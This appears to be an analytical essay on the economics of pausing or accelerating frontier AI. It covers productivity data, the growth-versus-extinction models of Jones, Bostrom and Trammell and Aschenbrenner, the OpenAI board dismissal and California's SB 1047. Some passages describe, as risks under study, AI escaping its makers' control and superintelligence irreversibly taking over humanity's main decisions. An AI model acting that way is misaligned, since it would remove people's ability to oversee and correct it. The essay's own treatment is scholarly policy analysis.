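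Factors other than AI can also raise output per hour. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* points to stricter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is fairly low. Their departure raises the average without making anyone more productive. People and machines may also have worked harder. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that strips out this effect grew by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, while the ordinary measure grew by 1.8%, according to Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*.

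The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees. In February 2026 he argued that American companies had finished preparing for AI and were starting to see results, as The Decoder reports in *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, which is above the current official figure. He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose work Keynes describes, offer better support for his view. They compared each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release with its earlier trend, and found that growth was unusually fast in industries where workers said AI saved them the most time. This suggests that AI helped, but those industries may have been improving for other reasons, and the workers estimated their own time savings.

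### From a faster worker to a richer country

An economy gains from AI only to the extent that people adopt it, use it for a substantial share of their work and get more done when they do. These quantities multiply. Todd reports that workers were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI raised output on those tasks by 14%, an average that Acemoglu drew from early studies, the whole economy would gain

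0.057 × 0.14 ≈ 0.8%.

Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is under 0.3 percentage points a year. Statisticians often revise their figures by more than that. They recently raised the annualised growth rate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, and in March the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. AI could therefore be adding a quarter of a point a year without anyone being able to detect it.

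Time saved on one task also doesn't fully carry over to overall productivity. If writing reports takes up a tenth of someone's week and AI halves the time, the person saves 5% of the week, and the client may still take a month to reply. Checking the AI's work takes time too. Acemoglu has dictated to his computer since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. According to the magazine Inc. Russia, he used a recent version of the software that advertised 99% accuracy, but the remaining 1% could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every letter.

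Companies may get the largest gains from a technology only after reorganising around it. Acemoglu compares this to electricity. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but only half of factories and homes had electricity in the 1920s. Brynjolfsson calls the usual pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls, because staff spend hours on training and redesign that produce nothing to sell, and later rises. This may well be happening with AI. It is also a very convenient explanation for weak early results, since a technology that never achieved much would produce them too.

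### How Acemoglu's forecast has fared

In 2024 Acemoglu made a much-quoted forecast of how much AI would add to total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment do not explain. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation. AI could affect 20% of tasks, companies would find 23% of those worth automating, the average cost saving on them would be 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value:

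0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66% over ten years.

In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's result. None of their inputs is more than three times his, but the formula multiplies the inputs together, so the differences compound. Someone could defend either set of inputs.

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimates. Lichtenberg (2026) reports one of roughly 0.55% over the next decade. According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, Acemoglu wrote in a July 2026 essay that he still expected AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, though he called his estimate of the share of work AI would take over "no more than a guesstimate". He concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but says few applications are both easy to adopt and useful enough to change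 how companies work.

He has been right so far that the national effect would be small, but this only weakly confirms his forecast, which amounts to 0.07 points a year, far too little to detect. One of his inputs already looks low. He expected AI to have a meaningful effect on about 4.6% of tasks within a decade, and workers were using it for 5.7% after less than two years. The two figures measure different things, since someone can use AI for a task without gaining much. But the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in three years, almost as much as he expects it to raise GDP in ten. His forecast for the decade is probably too low, though the data cannot yet rule it out.

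### Revenue and capital spending

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than any measure of productivity. Todd puts the combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was around $65 billion in September.

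These sums are revenue, and both companies must cover enormous computing bills before they make a profit. The sums are also small beside a world economy of more than $100 trillion. If every dollar spent on these companies' products produced five dollars of extra output, world output would rise by less than half a percent. The sales figures are therefore compatible with the weak national statistics.

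The largest technology companies are spending far more than this because they expect future demand. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. Tom's Hardware put the same four companies' spending in 2025 at about $410 billion.

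Building data centres adds to GDP even if it makes no one more productive. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, though Mint notes that such calculations do not subtract imported chips. Carollo and colleagues find that the investment boom has also raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation. A slowdown in frontier AI development might well hurt investors and builders before it measurably harmed productivity.

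### What a slowdown would postpone

Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms make little or no use of the AI models they can already buy. Acemoglu's research group is building a tool that shows teachers which parts of a lesson their pupils have not understood, and a medium-sized language model is enough for it. Existing capabilities also get cheaper. The Federal Reserve economists cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year, so work that costs a dollar today would cost about 11 cents in two years. A limit on all AI research would probably slow that trend, but a limit on capability might not.

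Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, makes the same distinction in *FP! Week In Review #41*. He thinks frontier AI is advancing extremely fast, but that companies will take a long time to reorganise around it. A frontier pause would stop only the technical advance.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the gain comes from each. The trials compare AI with no AI, but the useful comparison would be between this year's model and last year's in the same job. Surveys of executives cover only AI in general. The closest substitute is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, which gives scenarios to 2030 based on much the same kind of formula as Acemoglu's. In the modest scenario, AI can affect 20% of tasks, companies use it in 20% of possible cases, and the saving is 0.30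 on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding figures are 30%, 40% and 0.45 in the substantial scenario, and 50%, 60% and 0.80 in the extreme one. Labour's share is 60% in all three.

The share of tasks and the size of the saving depend mainly on how good the models are, while the remaining input is how widely companies use them. If models stay at the modest level but use spreads as widely as in the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.60, or 1.4%, compared with 3.2% if the models improve too. Stronger models therefore account for about 56% of the gain. In the extreme scenario, the gain would be 2.2% with models at the modest level and 14.4% with stronger ones, so stronger models account for 85%.

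The table applies these shares to the average yearly gains that the MIT Stone Center derives from the scenarios. It shows how many percentage points of productivity each kind of slowdown would postpone.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI progress and adoption stop for a year | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |
| Only the frontier stops for a year | 0 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| An audit holds up the frontier for a month | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

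In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, a one-year frontier pause would cost about $85 billion a year in the substantial scenario and $540 billion in the extreme one, until the country caught up. The table's zeros assume that the modest scenario describes models that already exist. If today's models are better than that, the table overstates the cost of a pause. It understates the cost if companies will adopt AI widely only once it becomes more capable and reliable. The yearly averages also hide how much the cost depends on timing. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, so losing a year then would cost far more than losing 2026.

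Few economists expect anything like that. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a reasonable guess. *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. All the groups expected almost no extra growth if AI progress is slow, only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year if it is moderate, and substantial gains only if it is rapid.

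An accelerationist who says that a frontier pause would sacrifice enormous gains therefore assumes rapid progress towards much more powerful AI, which is also the kind of AI that effective altruists worry about most. Someone who expects AI to remain a useful office tool has little reason to fear either a pause or a catastrophe. Economists who weigh growth against extinction risk have to consider the case where both are large.

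Stopping the spread of AI altogether would cost more than a frontier pause in every scenario, and some policies now in force come closer to doing that than a frontier pause does. In July 2026 New York became the first American state to impose a moratorium on very large new data centres. It lasts one year, but a long moratorium across many states could hold back AI tools for teachers as well as the next frontier model.

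## 2019 to 2026: economists and philosophers calculate how much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long people should keep using an AI that brings very fast growth but also a real danger of extinction. He thinks the two probably go together, because an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the paper is useful mainly for showing which assumptions change the answer.

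### When to switch the machine off

Jones's AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. It also carries a hazard of 1% a year, meaning a 1% chance of killing everyone in any year that humanity has survived to see. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans typically value the life of a 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. At the start, the 1% risk of death from running the AI for a year is therefore an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, against a gain of 10%. But as people get richer, they benefit less from another dollar, and staying alive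 matters more. They should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss is then 1% × 10 = 10%, which equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient. A coefficient of 1, called logarithmic utility, means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich someone already is. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is then worth 6 + ln(c) years of consumption. This reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4, so people should keep going until they are about 55 times richer. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is

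1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%.

With a coefficient of 2, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit, however high income gets. A year of life is then worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to today's. That value is 6 today and reaches 10 when c = 11/7. People should stop at that point, after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having run a 2% risk.

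If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on under any of these coefficients, because 2% × 6 = 12% already exceeds the 10% they would gain. Few people, whether or not they worry about AI, would claim to know the yearly risk that precisely.

Jones also notes that poor people have better reasons to accept the risk than rich people do. For someone with half the average consumption and a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of their own consumption. Even at a 2% yearly risk, that person would want the AI to run for more than five years, while the average American would want it off immediately. This gives some support to Masad's complaint that decels are typically rich people, but only if the growth reaches the poor, which Jones assumes.

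### Longer lives count for more than higher incomes

In a second model, society chooses once between using the AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, and never using it. Without the AI, growth stays at 2% and the death rate at 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. "Infinite" means that the AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

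| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2 or more, infinite wealth is hardly worth more risk than 10% growth, since both bring people close to the ceiling on well-being. Halving the death rate would justify far more risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does, and years of life are also what extinction would take away.

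Growth matters little once the medical benefit is included. In Jones's formula, with a coefficient of 2, an AI that halved the death rate without adding to growth would justify a risk of about 26%, while one that only raised growth to 10% would justify 4.9%. Profit and productivity are therefore poor reasons to accept Ord's one-in-ten risk, unless extra money stays unusually valuable as people get richer. Medicine could be a good enough reason if AI really would double lifespans.

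But these limits are for a choice between now and never. Jones says that if waiting would make the AI safer, it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and only then apply his calculation. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses for safety work. A coding error affected the results on pauses, and the corrected version, in August 2025, showed that some pause was best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, so their limits should be lower.

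In Jones's model, caring more about later generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI also extends lives. With infinite consumption, a coefficient of 2 and no medical benefit, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, as a longtermist would expect. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, AI doubles everyone's lifespan, so twice as many people are alive at any time, and a utilitarian would take a 50% risk of extinction to bring that about.

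This is compatible with Bostrom's conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" that safety comes far ahead of speed, because Jones and Bostrom address different questions. A longtermist might well take Jones's gamble if the only alternative were to do without AI forever. But anyone who could wait a few decades would get nearly all the benefit at a lower risk, because the delay would be a tiny part of a future that lasts a billion years.

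### A case for caution without future generations

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%, and Jones observes that many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at least that high. If policymakers value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, provided the money reduces the risk.

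Jones then built a fuller model and ran it with many combinations of assumptions. In most of them, he found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. One percent of a $30 trillion economy is $300 billion, less than half of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, a post in an investment newsletter, cites other results including 5.9% of GDP a year if the spending removes only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer at Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

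This is probably the best argument for caution for someone who rejects longtermism. It uses the same value of life that American officials use, and it doesn't depend on a billion-year future or a tiny chance of a vast benefit. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for preventing catastrophes of every kind. They point out that the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it implies that governments should reduce extinction risk even if this places extreme burdens on the people who elect them. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on this than they do.

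Jones, however, argues for spending on safety, and his $300 billion would not slow anything by itself. The same value of life can be used to assess a pause. In the most extreme economic scenario to 2030, a one-year frontier pause would cost America about $540 billion a year until it caught up. If catching up took ten years, the total would be $5.4 trillion. At $10 million a life, 340 million Americans should be willing to pay that much to cut their risk of death by 0.16 percentage points. In the milder scenario, which costs $85 billion a year, the equivalent cut over the same ten years is 0.025 points.

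Both are well below the 0.8 points in the rough break-even calculation for a year's delay to an AI that would end all deaths. If the cures are coming, a pause would therefore probably do more harm through lost cures than through lost output, which makes GDP the weaker argument for acceleration.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, reach a still more cautious conclusion. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such systems to take over the world's main decisions irreversibly, partly because companies that kept slow human managers would lose to those that did not. If the AI's goals match human flourishing, the economy might grow by 20% to 30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware. If they don't, humanity may die out, at once or later, when the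 AI learns something new or gains a new ability.

Growiec and Prettner then find that a benevolent planner with a realistic aversion to risk would spend a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might prefer never to build such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. That preference is overturned only if utility is unbounded, meaning that more consumption can raise well-being without limit, and even then the planner would spend a lot on safety. They conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on it.

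However, their planner weighs extinction risk against growth, which Jones's table suggests is the benefit that justifies the least risk. A planner who also expected AI to double lifespans would presumably accept more danger. Their assumption that AI will take over once it is good enough is also debatable, since people might keep control of some decisions even if that meant giving up some benefits.

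### Why standing still might be dangerous

All these calculations treat a world without advanced AI as safe from extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young researcher, questioned this assumption in a draft he posted on effective altruism's forum in 2019, and later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. They acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the movement helped fund a strong argument against slowing down.

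They begin with dangers that last as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Once people know how to build nuclear weapons or engineer a virus, each year brings another chance of disaster, until something makes the world safer. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−X).

If a stage of technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts ten years before better defences arrive, the chance of a catastrophe during it is 9.5%. If all technology moves twice as fast, the stage lasts five years and the chance is 4.9%. If technology stops at that stage, the chance reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would have to live through the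 nuclear standoffs again.

Acceleration can raise risk over the next few years and still lower total risk, because the safer period arrives sooner. Longtermism, usually associated with slowing down, can therefore favor speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner said in a 2025 presentation that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

The argument works only if there is a safer period to reach, and Thorstad had complained that longtermists gave little reason to expect one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that safety is a luxury. In their model, a planner divides what the economy can produce between consumption and protection, and new technology always adds to the danger unless the planner acts to reduce it. While people are poor, the planner accepts the danger in exchange for more consumption. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and their lives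 are worth more to them, so the planner gives up a larger share of consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard first rises and then falls towards zero. Economists call a similar pattern in pollution a Kuznets curve. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to be a longtermist.

This is a substantive answer to Thorstad, but it assumes that governments behave somewhat like the planner. A commenter on the 2019 draft objected that rich countries may still build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however much they consume. Growiec and Prettner's complaint about how little anyone spends on AI safety also casts doubt on that assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could make acceleration dangerous.

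Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that everything speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology. In that case, humanity may survive if technology grows slowly, but if it grows fast enough, danger increases faster than protection and catastrophe is eventually certain. AI safety partly fits this description. Better models can help with safety research, but faster chips do not speed up legislatures, courts or treaty negotiators. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens, a form of differential technological development, may do more good than changing the overall speed of research.

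The other difficulty is that some risk comes with each advance, not with the passing of time. If people train models whose abilities nobody can predict, the danger depends on how many they train. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that this kind of hazard, meaning the risk per unit of time, is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power k. Going twice as fast halves the time spent on each advance and multiplies the hazard by 2^k, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(k−1). If k is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because the same experiments carry the same danger whenever they happen. If k is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk, perhaps because people running several dangerous experiments at once learn less from each. These factors leave out changes in policy, and a society that expects to be much richer soon may take more care now.

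AI poses both kinds of risk. Advancing is risky because a new system could escape its makers' control as soon as they switch it on. Systems that help people design viruses also pose a risk for as long as defences are inadequate. Gan (2026) notes, in a model of pacing, that a pause removes the risk of advancing while it lasts but leaves the risk from existing systems. Someone who mainly fears the next training run can therefore accept everything Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove about time-based risk and still want slower AI development.

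*AI acceleration*, a post in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to present acceleration as the solution to AI risk. That claim goes well beyond the paper's result, which is about technology in general. In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state more carefully that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they would have to choose between growing faster and being safer. Nobody has shown whether AI development is now above or below that rate.

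### Bostrom counts only people now alive

Bostrom mentioned in 2003 that people who care only about those already alive have strong reasons to hurry. He developed this argument at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which assumes that superintelligence would cure disease and ageing if it went well. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who leaves the gun alone is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day.

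His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

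The 97% is the risk at which average life expectancy would be the same with or without superintelligence. Bostrom does not argue that people should take that risk, and hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of dying this year for a 3% chance of living to 1,400. The figure also leaves out the option of waiting, which he considers next.

Waiting lets researchers make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The wait that gives people now alive the most years of life is

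t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best wait is 0.67 years, or eight months. The table gives some of the other results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of the danger that safety work removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
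|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research goes very well, because the danger is soon gone. They are often short when it goes badly too, because waiting then does little to reduce the danger. Long waits come from high risks that fall slowly but steadily. For Ord's 10% risk, the formula gives a wait only if safety work removes more than about a fifth of the remaining danger each year.

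These waits are too short because the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year would kill about 200 million of the world's eight billion people in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 62 million, less than a third as many, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. At this lower rate, someone who accepts Ord's 10% should start to wait once safety work removes about 6% of the danger a year, rather than 20%. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait would be several years instead of eight months. The correction shrinks for long delays because today's population grows older and its death rate rises.

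Bostrom tries many refinements. Discounting later years of life at 3% a year generally lengthens the waits, since the centuries after a successful launch count for less. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good shortens them. He also allows for people valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. With all these refinements combined, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is 1.1 years, when the risk has fallen to 17.9%.

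The most practically important refinement divides the time before launch into two periods. Researchers can study only weaker systems until one capable of superintelligence exists. They can then test that system and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then slower gains as the easy problems run out. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the danger a year until then. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause after the system arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose when it arrives, the best plan would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have arrived.

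Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An accelerationist would like the first half and the Future of Life Institute the second, though the institute called for its pause in 2023, when Bostrom's approach would have had researchers hurrying. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits what Bostrom's models imply about the years before the system exists, but it fits less well afterwards, when in most of his scenarios people should delay using the finished system even though it could cure them.

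Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy. He warns that if an early pause seemed pointless, people might be unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and enforcing a worldwide halt could require a system of control that remains after the halt ends. He is more favourable to a leading company using up its own lead on extra precautions, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks any such lead is only a few months.

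### Why he tolerates more risk than in 2003

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom mostly counted everyone who might ever live, for whom a delay of a few decades is trivial. His 2026 analysis covers only people who already exist, many of whom would die during such a delay. He has not changed his mind about the earlier arithmetic. He says that he had planned to analyse future generations' interests too, but left them out because the paper was getting too long, and may never return to them. He also says that they would matter to any overall judgement about timing.

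An earlier post on the movement's forum, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), suggests how that analysis might go. It weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If only humanity's survival matters, individual deaths don't count, and the only risk of waiting is some other existential catastrophe. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year of safety work reduces the danger from superintelligence by more than the other existential risks add in that year.

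If the same 20% risk falls by 10% a year and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the best wait is about 29 years, which leaves a risk of just under 1% at launch. If other dangers carry a 1% chance each year, the best wait is about eight years and the risk at launch is about 9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more, so better safety methods might encourage them to launch sooner.

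Even someone who gives full weight to future generations should therefore want superintelligence eventually, unless the danger stays high whatever researchers do. Bostrom thought the same in 2002. "Decelerationist" is an awkward name for a view that favors eventually building superintelligence, although a 29-year wait would feel like a ban to anyone hoping that AI will save their life.

### What the disagreement depends on

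The next table starts from a case in Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, in which the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and changes one assumption at a time. All rows but the last use his death rate of 1 in 40, so waits of less than about a decade are probably too short.

| Assumption changed | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| The risk today is 5% | None |
| The risk today is 50% | 9.4 years |
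| Safety work removes 1% of the danger a year | None |
| Safety work removes 50% of the danger a year | 2.6 years |
| Successful AI adds 20 years of life, not 1,360 | 10.8 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk a year | 29 years |

The answer depends most on whose lives count, which no experiment can settle. But even a voter who cares only about living people should wait nearly 11 years if AI will extend life by decades rather than centuries, so that view does not always favour acceleration. Accelerationists who rely on medicine need to believe in something close to an end to ageing. Those who rely on higher incomes need extra consumption to keep its value. Jones calculates an acceptable risk of 35% for 10% growth if it does, and 4.9% if it loses value at the rate many economists assume.

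With all other assumptions unchanged, raising the estimated risk from 5% to 50% also lengthens the recommended wait from zero to more than nine years.

Evidence could help most in settling how much a delay reduces the danger, but very little exists. Safety researchers can count the faults they find and fix in today's models, but nobody knows how to convert that count into percentage points of extinction risk.

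Every model above has a single planner who can choose the date, but real companies each choose their own. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving every company more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses beyond a certain level of resources. A policy that slows the race can therefore make its outcome safer or more dangerous.

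## November 2023 to summer 2026: the label in a boardroom, a state bill and election campaigns

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days, people in Silicon Valley were calling the dismissal an attack on progress by effective altruists. Similar charges followed over a California safety bill and in national politics.

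### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

A lot of money depended on Altman. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Microsoft had committed a reported $13 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

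Andreessen shared posts that called Altman's dismissal a victory for "decels", and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Two of the directors did have ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. But the board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, so the dismissal needed the votes of all four others. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, had no comparable known tie.

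When OpenAI's directors removed Altman, they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* recounts. They did not ask the company to slow down. Emmett Shear, the self-described doomer who ran OpenAI for a few days, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear added that he would not have taken the job without their support for selling OpenAI's models.

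In May 2024, Toner said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024) that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it outright. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she also said Altman did not tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, gave them inaccurate information about safety processes, and lied to some of them while trying to push her off the board.

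After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that the board had lost trust in Altman and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They thought the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". O'Brien and Hadero report that Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters the old board had acted in good faith.

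OpenAI released only its own summary, and its new directors had good reason to want the matter closed. But Toner and the company both described a quarrel about trust, even though their interests were opposed.

Safety still mattered indirectly, because directors cannot judge whether a company is careful if its chief executive misinforms them about its safety checks. Effective altruism may also have affected how much risk some of them would accept. The New York Times reported that when executives warned Toner that OpenAI might collapse, she replied that a collapse could be consistent with the board's mission. According to The Information, the board also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Amodei declined. An investor could reasonably find this alarming, but it does not show that the directors wanted slower AI, since a merged company would presumably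 have kept building it.

### California's SB 1047

A few months later, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that computation. A start-up that trained a powerful model for $50 million would have been exempt, however much computation it used.

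Developers of larger models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

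One of the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had a clear tie to effective altruism. It is the political arm of a research group that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for guaranteed incomes. None of them sought a pause through the bill, though its rule on unreasonable risk could have held back a particular model. Wiener told KQED that people were already attempting the harms he had in mind, such as attacks on the electric grid.

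OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed such regulation on an illusion of existential risk spread by "a handful of delusional think-tanks". Other opponents said it would drive AI companies out of California and that Congress should make rules of this kind.

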